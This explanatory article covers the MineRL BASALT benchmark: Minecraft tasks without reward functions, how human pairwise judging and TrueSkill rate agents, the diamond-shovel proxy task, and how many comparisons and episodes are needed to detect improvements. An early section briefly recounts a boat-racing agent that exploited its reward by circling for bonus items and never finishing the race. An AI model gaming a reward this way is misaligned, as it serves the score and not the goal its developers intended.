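# Using a rewarded proxy task to develop agents for tasks that have no reward function

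## Tasks that have no reward function

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. A separate piece of code, the reward function, scores how well the program is doing, and the program learns from that score. Many ordinary tasks have no reward function. For example, nobody has written code that checks whether a new house suits the village around it, although most people could tell at a glance. Researchers who want a program to build such a house need people to judge its attempts, which is slow and expensive, so they often develop their methods on a substitute task that has a reward function.

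The clearest example is MineRL BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), which is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up, carry and place blocks in a large open world. It ran as a research competition in 2021 and 2022, and its organisers then turned it into a standing benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can compare methods. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), the paper that sets out the benchmark, lists five tasks. Four have only a description in English and no reward function. The fifth, crafting a diamond shovel, has a reward function and is included to speed up work on the other four.

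### Agents, episodes and rewards

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, here a Minecraft world. A BASALT agent receives the pixels on the screen, as a human player would, and responds with key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. It has no access to the game's internal records, such as a list of nearby blocks. An episode is one attempt at a task. Minecraft generates each world from a number called the seed, so two agents that start from the same seed face the same hills and the same village. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, including the screen images, key presses and mouse movements. The BASALT demonstrations total nearly 14,000 videos, or 361 hours of play.

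Treechop, an older Minecraft task described on MineRL's *General Information* page, has a simple reward function. The agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns +1 for every log it collects, and the episode ends at 64 logs. This reward needs very little code because the game already counts what a player carries. Many Minecraft tasks are similar. For example, the success conditions in *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a suite of 80 tasks, include having at least one oak log, at least four oak planks or at least one crafting table.

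For the house-building task, a programmer could check for walls, a roof and a door, but an agent could satisfy that check with a sandstone box in a snowy village. If the programmer adds a rule about materials, the agent could build a box from the right materials in the middle of a farmer's field. Each rule leaves some case uncovered, and Milani and colleagues make much the same point, that whoever writes a reward function has to list in advance every outcome and constraint that matters.

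An incomplete list does harm because, as Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, the proposal for the first competition, training treats the reward function as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation that can arise. Training therefore pushes the agent to exploit whatever gaps the programmer left. In their example, an agent trained on the points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle forever collecting bonus items and never finished the race.

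A reward function for a village house may still be possible. The organisers chose tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write, and they deliberately did not provide one because, according to AIcrowd's *Problem Statements* page for the competition, real-world tasks do not come with one.

### The four BASALT tasks

The wording and time limits below come from the 2022 competition, as reproduced in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023).

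| Task | Where the agent starts, and with what | Time limit | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains, empty-handed | 3 minutes (3,600 steps) | Find a cave without digging down from the surface; end the episode inside it |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountains, with a water bucket, cobblestone, a pickaxe and a shovel | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | Build a "beautiful waterfall", then take a "scenic picture" of it |
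| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village, with fences, gates and animal feed | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | Pen at least two animals of one kind next to a house, without harming the village |
| BuildVillageHouse | A village, with building materials for many climates | 12 minutes (14,400 steps) | Build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, without harming the village; then show it from all sides |

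FindCave looks the easiest to check, since whether a player is standing in a cave is close to a plain fact. But the agent has only pixels, and the 2021 rules barred participants from extracting other information from the game, even during training, so they could not use a cave detector built from the game's internal map. The rationale was that developers in the real world usually have no perfect simulator to consult.

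In the waterfall task, code could perhaps detect falling water, but it would be harder to check whether something is "beautiful" or "scenic". Minecraft has no camera, so the agent takes its picture by pressing the ESCAPE key, which ends the episode, and the final screen counts as the photograph. (In 2021 the agent threw a snowball instead.) An agent can succeed at making a waterfall but do poorly on the picture. The agent from GoUp, the team that won in 2022, made waterfalls at a rate close to that of human players, but the judges rated it well below them on its choice of location and the quality of the picture.

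Most of the animal pen task can be judged by counting two animals, one species and one gate. The ban on harm is harder to judge. The organisers' examples of harm are taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. In the same instructions, they allow the player to kill an animal of the wrong kind that has wandered into the new pen, and to reshape the ground near a house to make room. Whether the player may kill an animal or dig up the ground therefore depends on whose animal or ground it is.

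A program can't judge the house just by comparing it with a plan, even though MineRL's documentation links to block-by-block plans of the buildings in each type of village. The organisers told participants that an exact copy was unnecessary and that they were more interested in "slight deviations" within the same style, so the judge has to decide whether a deviation is slight and whether the house still fits the style.

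All four tasks also require the agent to stop at the right moment. Human players sometimes fail to do this too. The demonstrations include 67 recordings in which the player finds a cave, explores it, leaves and looks for other caves, and at least one in which the player finishes a waterfall and looks at it for three minutes until time runs out.

BASALT is still in use, and agents have got much better at it. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, call its objectives "intentionally fuzzy and hard-to-verify". After only five hours of in-game practice without any reward, their agent reached the highest success rate on FindCave and MakeWaterfall of any method they compared.

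### Learning from demonstrations

An agent can learn without a reward function if it has another source to learn from, such as recordings of a person doing the task. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to predict what the person did at each moment. If o₁, …, oₜ are the screen images up to moment t and aₜ is the person's action at t, training adjusts the agent π to minimise the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over all recorded moments. This makes the agent more likely to press the same keys as the person.

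Most agents in the 2022 competition started from a model that had already learned a good deal about Minecraft in this way. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play while software logged their keys and mouse. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer a player's inputs from video alone. This model then labelled roughly 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and they trained an agent, VPT, on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning. VPT could chop trees and craft simple items with no further training. The BASALT organisers gave participants VPT and, as a baseline to beat, a version trained further on the demonstrations for each task.

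Behavioural cloning produces a prediction error, but this can be a misleading score for an agent. Shah and colleagues report that on MakeWaterfall, the behavioural cloning baseline from the 2021 competition learned to walk up to waterfalls but did not typically make one, presumably because pouring the water is a tiny fraction of what the demonstrators do. An average demonstration of this task in the later dataset lasts 84 seconds, or nearly 1,700 predictions at 20 per second. An agent can get almost all of them right and still miss the few that make the waterfall.

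### What a developer loses

Suppose a developer doubles the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the agent. In Treechop, the developer runs the old and new agents for 20 episodes each and keeps the one that collects more logs on average. A computer can repeat this test for dozens of settings overnight.

In BuildVillageHouse, the same experiment produces 40 videos of up to 12 minutes each, or as much as eight hours of footage. Someone has to watch it and decide whether 20 bad houses are slightly better than 20 other bad ones. This was a realistic description of the work in 2021, when all entries for this task received roughly similar scores. A real improvement can easily go unnoticed, and a developer who hopes a change has helped is not the most reliable judge of whether it did.

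The organisers of the first BASALT competition came to think that the lack of a reward function had reduced participation. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang et al., 2022) compares it with its sister competition, MineRL Diamond, which was also set in Minecraft but had a fixed reward function. Diamond drew around 450 registered participants and 1,190 submissions (about 2.6 per participant), while BASALT drew around 300 participants and 271 submissions (about 0.9 per participant). Only about five BASALT teams did something other than modify or extend the baseline code.

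They suspect several causes. Without a reward function, it was hard for a team to judge "whether a particular change was good". Even FindCave, which the organisers had meant to be the easy task, was too difficult for fast iteration, because a developer has little to compare when the agent nearly always fails. A public leaderboard, on which participants rated one another's agents, should have helped teams judge their changes, but it gathered too few ratings. The final ranking was completely different, so a team that had tuned its agent to the leaderboard would have been following noise.

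They say they only suspect this and have not measured it. They also blame a clumsy submission system that had to handle four tasks, which could explain the low number of submissions even without the missing reward. Diamond had also been running since 2019 and had a following. Still, the complaint about feedback matches what the task descriptions would lead one to expect, and the leaderboard's failure is documented.

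### Training, evaluating and developing without a reward

The phrase "without a reward" covers three situations, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Training without a reward means that the learning algorithm does not use one, though a reward function may still exist. Imitation learning, including behavioural cloning, is an example. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as learning from an expert's demonstrations when the reward function is not revealed to the agent. Shah and colleagues noted in their 2021 proposal that researchers usually test such methods on standard benchmarks by checking whether the agent earns a high score, even though it never saw the score in training. They thought this was a poor test because the environment itself often reveals the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven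 purely by curiosity score well.

When a task has no reward function, no program can grade the finished agent. BASALT's tasks have no reward function by design, so its organisers show human judges pairs of videos and turn their verdicts into ratings with a system called TrueSkill.

Developing a method without a reward function means having no score for choosing between versions of it. In a paper on imitation learning, the use of such a score is easy to miss, because the agents learn from demonstrations. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), for example, studies algorithms that learn to control two-armed robots by imitation, but it used reward to choose their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. A search program tried many combinations, tested each at ten points during training, and looked for the highest average reward over ten attempts.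 Nobody can run that search on BuildVillageHouse, which has no reward function.

Human judges could in principle stand in for the reward function at every step of development. The 2021 organisers estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to pay for it only once, at the end. At that rate, a search over 50 settings would cost $5,000 for a single round of testing one idea.

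A proxy task is a task with a reward function that a researcher uses during development in place of the real task, which is the reward-free task whose outcome the researcher cares about. In BASALT, the real tasks are the cave, the waterfall, the pen and the house. The proxy is ObtainDiamondShovel, which rewards the agent for each new item on the way to a diamond shovel. Milani and colleagues added it "to enable quick iteration". They also use the word "proxy" for simple counts on the real tasks, such as how many blocks an agent places while it builds a house. Those counts are better called simple measurements, because they come from the real task. The shovel task contains no village and no house, so a high score on it is useful for house-building only if the changes that raise the score also tend to produce better houses.

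## Judging the real tasks by human comparison

In BASALT, human judges decide which of two houses is better. Milani and colleagues require human judges for the final evaluation in the standing benchmark, though researchers may use other measurements while they develop an agent. The resulting rankings are mostly believable, but they are so expensive that a developer could test only a few changes this way.

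### From an agent to a verdict

The organisers set some seeds aside for testing, so agents first encounter those worlds during the evaluation. The benchmark has eleven of these seeds for each task. Every agent attempts the task from the same seeds, and the researcher records each attempt as a video. In 2022 the organisers also recorded two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, to mark the top and bottom of the performance range.

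A web page picks one of the four tasks at random and shows a judge the task description, some example videos, and two new videos of different agents that started from the same seed. Sharing a seed removes much of the luck from the comparison. With different seeds, one agent might look better only because it started in a village with flat ground to build on.

The judge answers several specific questions, such as whether each player harmed the village, and then says which player is better overall, choosing left, right or draw. This last answer determines the ranking. The judge must also justify the choice in at least 100 characters. In one comparison of two houses, the judge preferred the player on the right but added that "he failed to use the appropriate type of block".

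The written reason is mainly a check on the judges, who are paid a fixed sum per answer and can earn the most by clicking at random. For 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They admitted only workers who had completed more than 10,000 jobs, had at least 99% of their work accepted, and passed a quiz on Minecraft (which creatures can hurt a player, for instance). Even so, the organisers threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, because the reasons were duplicated or irrelevant. Milani and colleagues recommend requiring a written reason in similar competitions.

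After each answer, software updates the agents' ratings and uses them to choose the next pair, the one whose result should reduce uncertainty the most. A match between an expert human and the random agent adds almost no information because the result is predictable, while a match between two agents with similar ratings adds much more. As a result, judges see many pairs of equally bad agents, which probably raises the number of draws.

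### Why judges compare agents instead of marking them

Milani and colleagues asked judges to compare two videos side by side. They rejected the simpler method of marking each video out of ten because many BASALT attempts are partial failures, which are hard to mark. One judge might give a pen with three sides and no animals a 4, and another might give it a 6. In a comparison, the judge only has to say whether that pen is better than the other attempt.

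Rating single runs can work when a task breaks down into definite steps. In *MineExplorer* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark for language-model agents, people watched runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and rated each on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4 when a program detected that the agent had completed every milestone, and below 3 when it had completed none. But this compares full success with complete failure. A BASALT developer usually has to distinguish between two agents that both partly fail, and small differences in how judges use the scale could easily hide the difference between the agents.

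Researchers still use paired judging for work that is hard to score. In *GAMEGO* (2026), which trains AI systems to write video games, six hired reviewers play both games in a pair from start to finish, without knowing which model made which, and choose the first, the second or a tie. *MCU* (2023), another Minecraft benchmark, criticises BASALT's reliance on human ratings because collecting them is laborious, and uses language models as judges instead.

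### How TrueSkill turns verdicts into ratings

Wins, losses and draws don't directly give a ranking, since agent A may beat B and B may beat C without A and C ever being compared. BASALT computes a ranking from these results with TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel designed at Microsoft to match players of similar ability in online games (*TrueSkill*).

TrueSkill assumes that each agent has a fixed but unknown skill. Its performance in each match varies randomly around that skill with standard deviation β. An agent wins if its performance exceeds its opponent's by more than a margin ε, and a smaller gap produces a draw. The designers set ε from how often draws occur in practice.

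The system describes each agent's skill with a mean μ, which is the current best estimate, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose agent 1 has just beaten agent 2. The update first combines the sources of uncertainty and measures how far ahead the winner already was:

- c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²
- t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c and e = ε/c

It then computes two correction terms, in which φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability:

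- v = φ(t − e)/Φ(t − e)
- w = v(v + t − e)

Finally it changes the ratings:

- μ₁ becomes μ₁ + (σ₁²/c)v, and μ₂ becomes μ₂ − (σ₂²/c)v
- each σ² becomes σ²(1 − (σ²/c²)w)

The term v is close to zero when a strong favourite wins and grows with the size of an upset, so surprising results move the ratings more. Each agent's shift is also proportional to its own σ², so the most uncertain ratings move furthest. After a draw, the same equations apply with different formulas for v and w, and the two means move towards each other.

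For example, on the scale Microsoft used for Xbox Live, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3, and β is half of σ. If ε is set to match a draw rate of 37%, the overall rate in the 2022 BASALT evaluation, it is about 2.8. When one new agent beats another, the winner's μ rises to about 30, the loser's falls to about 20, and each σ falls to about 7.1. If they draw, both μ values stay at 25 and each σ falls to about 6.5.

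Suppose that a new agent beats an established one with μ = 30 and σ = 1. The new agent's μ rises from 25 to about 34, while the established agent's μ falls only from 30 to 29.9. The new agent's rating changes more because its skill was less certain before the match.

Elo, the older rating system familiar from chess, keeps one number per player and does not estimate uncertainty. The winner gains as many points as the loser loses. Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo partly because it estimates uncertainty and partly because it can rate more than two contestants in one match. BASALT does not use multi-contestant matches, since each judge sees only two videos.

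TrueSkill's advantage in accuracy over Elo depends on how evenly matched the players are. Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on games from the trial version of the shooter Halo 2. In one-against-one games, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. They then took the fifth of the games that each system rated as most evenly matched and predicted those with the other system. Elo was wrong on 40.6% of the games chosen using TrueSkill, while TrueSkill was wrong on only 30.8% of those chosen using Elo. Close matches matter most to a developer, because a small change to an agent produces an opponent of nearly equal skill.

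Better methods than either may exist, and one that needs fewer answers would mean less work for the human judges. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot and Kaisers, 2026) compares ranking methods by how quickly each approaches the true ranking as results come in. A recent method called Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on results from real Atari-playing agents.

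### One score from four tasks

Agents receive a separate TrueSkill rating for each task, and the competitions needed a single winner. The organisers took the mean of each rating, x, and converted it to

(x − m)/max(s, 1)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of x across all the agents rated on that task. They then averaged the results over the four tasks. (The 2022 rules specify a sum, which gives the same order.) The subtraction and division put the tasks on a common scale, so that a task with widely spread ratings does not dominate. The uncertainties play no part in this step.

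The minimum of 1 is meant for tasks on which everyone performs about equally. On those tasks s is tiny, and dividing by it would turn chance differences into large ones. The 2021 proposal by Shah and colleagues had no such minimum and planned to scale the scores on every task to a standard deviation of 1.

The 2021 results show why the floor matters. In the retrospective by Shah and colleagues, scores on BuildVillageHouse range only from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The TrueSkill uncertainty for a single submission was typically about 0.7, nearly eight times as large, so the order of the teams was almost entirely noise. Without the floor, the formula would have multiplied the differences between teams' scores by about eleven.

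It would also have changed the winner. The floor applied to three of the four tasks that year, all except MakeWaterfall. If the published scores are rescaled so that every task has a standard deviation of 1, the top four teams come out like this:

| Team | Published average | Average without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.29 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.65 |

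KAIROS won the competition because of its outstanding waterfall agent, but it would have finished fourth without the floor. The floor is the better choice, since scoring without it rewards luck on the house task. Its drawback is that house-building, which the organisers meant to be the hardest task, had almost no influence on who won.

### What the 2022 evaluation found

In the 2022 evaluation, 65 judges gave 3,049 valid answers about 17 agents: the entries from 13 teams, the behavioural cloning baseline, the random agent and the two human experts. These are the normalised scores of the main agents.

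| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
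| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The order is what anyone would expect, with the humans on top and the random agent at the bottom on every task. This is reassuring about the method. GoUp covered a little over a third of the distance from the baseline to the better human. Most of its lead came from the waterfall and the house, for which the team had trained image classifiers to find a suitable spot and then written scripts to do the building. (The text of the 2022 report gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91.)

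The scores are much less informative lower in the published table. Three of the eleven teams averaged only 0.04 to 0.06 below the baseline that the organisers provided.

The organisers reported that judges took 5.12 minutes per answer on average, though their timings for the separate tasks give an average closer to 5.4. They had expected 15 minutes and paid $3.75 per answer, so the judges earned about $44 an hour instead of the intended $15. The evaluation cost $14,849 in total, or $4.87 per valid answer. This was about $870 per agent, compared with about $100 per submission in the 2021 plan.

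Many answers were draws:

| Task | Valid answers | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 44% |

Because draws were so common on the last two tasks, the organisers collected extra answers for them. Draws were still much less common than in 2021, when they made up 80% of answers. The 2022 agents did better and differed more from one another, which should make them easier to separate. The organisers also note that they had moved from a small pool of contractors to Mechanical Turk, so some of the change may come from the judges. Including two experts and a random agent, which are easy to tell from everything else, may have helped as well.

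### The price of testing one change

Suppose a developer has changed an agent and wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. If the change did nothing, the new version should win half of the comparisons that don't end in a draw. Suppose instead that it has improved and wins 60% of them.

The usual standard is a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. By the standard formula, the number of decisive answers needed is

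n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

Draws increase the number of answers needed. At the 2022 draw rates, getting 194 decisive answers requires between 269 answers in total for FindCave and 348 for the animal pen. At $4.87 per answer, these would cost roughly $1,300 to $1,700. They would take judges between 22 and 36 hours, depending on the task. At the 2021 draw rate of 80%, 970 answers would be needed, at a cost of about $4,700.

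The cost depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| New version's share of decisive answers | Decisive answers needed | Total answers at 28–44% draws | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 29 | 41–52 | $200–250 |
| 70% | 47 | 66–85 | $320–410 |
| 60% | 194 | 269–348 | $1,300–1,700 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,086–1,404 | $5,300–6,800 |

So human judging is affordable for checking a breakthrough but impractical for ordinary tuning, where most useful changes are small. Testing 50 settings against the current agent at the 60% level would cost $65,000 to $85,000 for one task. If none of the settings made a difference, one or two would probably still look like improvements by chance.

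These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they assume that every answer is independent. With eleven held-out seeds and one video per seed, the old and new versions yield only eleven pairs of videos, so the developer would have to show each pair about 25 times to collect 269 answers. Those answers would show precisely what people think of the eleven attempts, but not how the agent behaves in other villages. The developer therefore has to run both agents on a few hundred additional seeds, which a computer can do unattended.

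### How far to trust a ranking

After thousands of comparisons, the top three teams in 2021 averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues say in the retrospective that a second evaluation might well put them in a different order. If each task score has an uncertainty of about 0.7 and the errors are independent, the average of four scores has an uncertainty of about 0.35, nearly six times the gap between first and second place.

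With fewer comparisons the ranking can fail, as the public leaderboard did in 2021, when participants judged one another's agents. They had to compare other people's agents before submitting a second one of their own, and a full set of submissions was supposed to require one or two hours of comparisons. The organisers also ran a lottery with prizes for people who contributed, but the final evaluation still ranked the teams completely differently from the leaderboard.

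The organisers blame the lack of answers. The judges were also different, since paid contractors did the final comparisons and competitors and volunteers did the public ones, so the number of answers may not be the whole explanation. The leaderboard's errors could have kept good entries from being judged. According to the proposal, if judging every entry had proved too expensive, the organisers would have used the public ranking to choose which ones to judge. They later recommended that future competitions either make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

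A score also has meaning only within the group of agents that produced it. KAIROS scored 2.81 on MakeWaterfall in 2021, and the better of the two human experts scored 2.42 in 2022, but this doesn't show that KAIROS made better waterfalls than an expert player. In 2021 the zero point was the average of ten teams and a weak baseline, so 2.81 meant that KAIROS was far ahead of a poor group. In 2022 the group included the two experts, who raised the average and left most teams with negative scores.

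A plain success rate avoids this problem, and Ryu and colleagues used one in October 2026. They ran their agent from the eleven 2022 seeds and counted an attempt at FindCave as a success if the agent entered a cave or ravine. For MakeWaterfall, the agent had to place the water and end the episode facing the waterfall. Their self-taught agent succeeded in 82% of attempts at FindCave and 36% at MakeWaterfall, while humans succeeded in 95% and 100%. It never succeeded at the pen or the house. Other researchers can compare their agents with these percentages without hiring anyone, but eleven attempts is a small number. A second version of the agent, trained on recorded human actions, scored 91% on FindCave with only one more success.

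The success rate also leaves out most of what the judges were meant to assess. Unlike a judge, it doesn't distinguish an ugly house from a handsome one. In the same tests, GoUp's scripts built a house successfully 91% of the time and humans 100%, but the 2022 judges rated GoUp at 1.11 on that task and the humans at about 2.3.

### Placing a new agent among the old ones

A researcher with a new agent does not have to repeat the $14,849 evaluation, because the organisers published all 3,049 comparisons, the videos used in them and the software for the judging page. The researcher runs the new agent from the same held-out seeds, adds its videos to the page and asks judges to compare them with the stored videos of the 17 earlier agents. TrueSkill then computes ratings from the old and new answers together. The new agent's rating starts with a large uncertainty and settles quickly, as in the example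 above, while the earlier agents' ratings barely change.

In the original evaluation, each agent took part in about 90 comparisons per task. Giving a new agent the same number on all four tasks would require about 360 answers and cost about $1,750. That is reasonable for reporting results on a finished agent, but far too expensive to repeat after every change.

The stored answers are also an imperfect basis for comparison because the new judges will be different people from those of 2022. The organisers suspected that a change of judges had affected the draw rate, and a researcher who recruits from another pool may mix two standards without noticing. The researcher can check for this by having the new judges repeat some of the old comparisons and seeing whether they agree with the original judges.

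The normalised scores also change when the group changes. Suppose someone adds an agent that plays about as well as the human experts, with a score of 2.4 on FindCave. The group's mean and standard deviation both rise, and GoUp's score on that task falls from 0.31 to about 0.16, although no judge has re-evaluated GoUp. Anyone who reports a new agent therefore has to recompute every score in the table instead of copying the ones from 2022.

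## The diamond-shovel task and how it is scored

Scoring ObtainDiamondShovel, the proxy task in BASALT, takes only computer time. The score's usefulness to a developer depends on the size of each reward and on how the results of many episodes are combined.

### From a log to a diamond shovel

The agent starts with no items, at a random place in a random world, and has 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play. MineRL's documentation lists thirteen rewarded items. The recipes below are from ordinary Minecraft.

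| Item | How the player gets it | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Break part of a tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | One log makes four | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | Two planks make four | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | Four planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks and two sticks, at the table | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | Eight cobblestones | 32 | 67 |
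| Stone pickaxe | Three cobblestones and two sticks | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | Mine it with the stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace, with fuel | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | Three ingots and two sticks | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | Mine it with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |
| Diamond shovel | One diamond and two sticks | 2,048 | 3,619 |

The order is nearly fixed because each pickaxe can mine only certain blocks. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone but not iron, and a stone pickaxe can mine iron but not diamonds. Diamonds are also rare and lie deep underground, near lava and monsters. An agent that dies on the way can lose everything it has made.

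Fifteen minutes is tight even for a person. Baker and colleagues' contractors took a median of 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. When the goal was a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, they had an iron pickaxe within ten minutes in 57% of episodes and a diamond in 15%.

The first twelve rewards are the same as in ObtainDiamond, the task used in the MineRL Diamond competitions. According to MineRL's documentation, ObtainDiamond rewards the agent for each item only the first time the agent obtains it. Another version of the task rewards the agent every time, so it can keep earning points by chopping wood.

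Milani and colleagues describe the shovel task as harder than ObtainDiamond because it adds a crafting step. Crafting also takes more steps in the 2022 simulator, where an agent has to open the inventory and move items with the mouse, as the organisers explained in AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*. In the 2021 Diamond competition, an agent with the right materials could craft a pickaxe with a single command. Because the same item now takes more work to obtain but earns the same reward, a 2021 ObtainDiamond score is not comparable with a shovel score, even on the twelve items the tasks share.

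### What the last two steps do to an average

The diamond and the shovel together are worth 3,072 of the 3,619 points, or 85%. The shovel alone is worth more than the other twelve items combined.

Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) explain in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the steep increase is meant to favour agents that get closer to a diamond over agents that reliably collect the early items. An agent that completes the whole sequence in one episode out of ten and fails to cut a single log in the other nine averages 362 points, while an agent that smelts iron every time but never gets further averages 291.

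As a result, an average score mostly measures how often two rare events happen, and it can hide which of them changed. For example, one agent that always makes an iron pickaxe might find a diamond in 20% of episodes but never make a shovel, and average 752. Another that always makes the pickaxe might find a diamond in 10% of episodes and always turn it into a shovel, and average 854. The second agent's higher average comes from being better at one recipe, even though it finds diamonds half as often. Under ObtainDiamond's rewards, the first agent would score higher, 752 to 649.

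In the 2021 Diamond competition, before the shovel was added, the organisers averaged each entry's total reward over 100 episodes. WinOrGoHome won the track with looser rules, averaging 645.55. Its 21 diamonds contributed 215 points, or a third of that score, and the rest came from earlier items. If the agent had made a shovel from every diamond, its average would have been about 1,076, with 60% coming from diamonds and shovels.

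Rare, large rewards also make the average noisy. Suppose an agent always reaches the iron pickaxe, finds a diamond in 10% of episodes and makes the shovel whenever it finds one. It scores either 547 or 3,619 in each episode, and its true average is 854. Over 20 episodes, a single extra diamond raises the measured average by 154 points, so the measured average is typically off by about 200.

### The best of twenty episodes

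In the 2022 BASALT competition, the organisers, Milani and colleagues, ran each shovel agent for 20 episodes, each in a fresh world, and scored it by its highest episode total rather than its average. According to the challenge rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* page, the worlds came from fixed seeds and the maximum was meant "to reflect the best case performance of the submission".

If an agent finds a diamond with probability p in each independent episode, its chance of finding at least one in 20 episodes is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. The table also gives the average score of an agent that always makes the iron pickaxe and turns every diamond into a shovel.

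| Diamond rate | Chance of at least one diamond in 20 episodes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40% | 624 |
| 5% | 64% | 701 |
| 10% | 88% | 854 |
| 20% | 99% | 1,161 |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 1,776 |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 3,005 |

An agent that succeeds in 10% of episodes and one that succeeds in 20% would therefore usually both score 3,619. They would tie 87% of the time, the better agent would score higher 12% of the time, and the worse one would score higher 1% of the time. Above 20%, the best-of-20 score hardly changes, so an agent that succeeds in 80% of episodes looks the same as one that succeeds in 40%.

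Taking the average of the same 20 episodes would help only a little. The true averages of the 10% and 20% agents differ by 307 points, but the measured difference has a standard error of about 340. To tell the two rates apart, the developer needs more episodes. By the same statistical standard as for the human comparisons, the number for each agent is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199

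So each agent needs about 200 episodes, ten times the number in the 2022 protocol. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as from 10% to 12%, takes about 3,800 episodes per agent.

This is still fast compared with human judging. Kanervisto and colleagues report that each copy of the 2021 simulator runs at up to 300 steps per second. At that speed, a full episode takes one minute and 200 episodes take three hours and 20 minutes, although the agent's own computation adds time. A developer can also run several copies at once.

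### Teaching newcomers and testing changes

Best-of-20 is a poor score for comparing methods, but the 2022 shovel task was an introductory track meant to teach newcomers the code and the submission system. Milani and colleagues say they took the maximum because they did not want to encourage people to compete on it. The rules kept entries to this track separate from entries to the four real tasks, and the best shovel agents won no "top solution" prize.

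Newcomers also started close to the goal. MineRL's *NeurIPS 2022* baseline kit, the code repository that the organisers supplied for the track, included an agent that found a diamond about 10% of the time and sometimes crafted a diamond pickaxe. Participants had to make it craft a shovel instead. At that diamond rate, the baseline had an 88% chance of scoring at least 1,571. A participant who taught it one more recipe, without improving its mining, would usually have reached the maximum of 3,619. The shovel environment also lists the agent's inventory, which the real tasks do not, so a hand-written rule could check for a diamond and then open the crafting menu.

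The diamond-shovel task is a sensible exercise for someone learning how to submit an agent. The goal is clear, a small amount of work is likely to earn a reward, and there is no wait for judges.

The 2023 benchmark *BEDD* gave the task another purpose, which is to let developers iterate quickly on methods for the real tasks. Milani and colleagues also suggest that the task may help researchers who train models to predict reward, since they can compare the predictions with the true reward. Developers using the task for quick iteration need to know whether a change improved the agent, and they can't tell that from the best of 20 episodes.

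*BEDD*'s evaluation rules are written for the four reward-free tasks, so developers have to choose their own score for the diamond-shovel task. The most useful score is probably the share of episodes in which the agent obtains each item, measured over at least 200 episodes. Developers can also report the average reward as a single summary number. When they compare two versions of an agent, both should start from the same seeds, as in the human comparisons.

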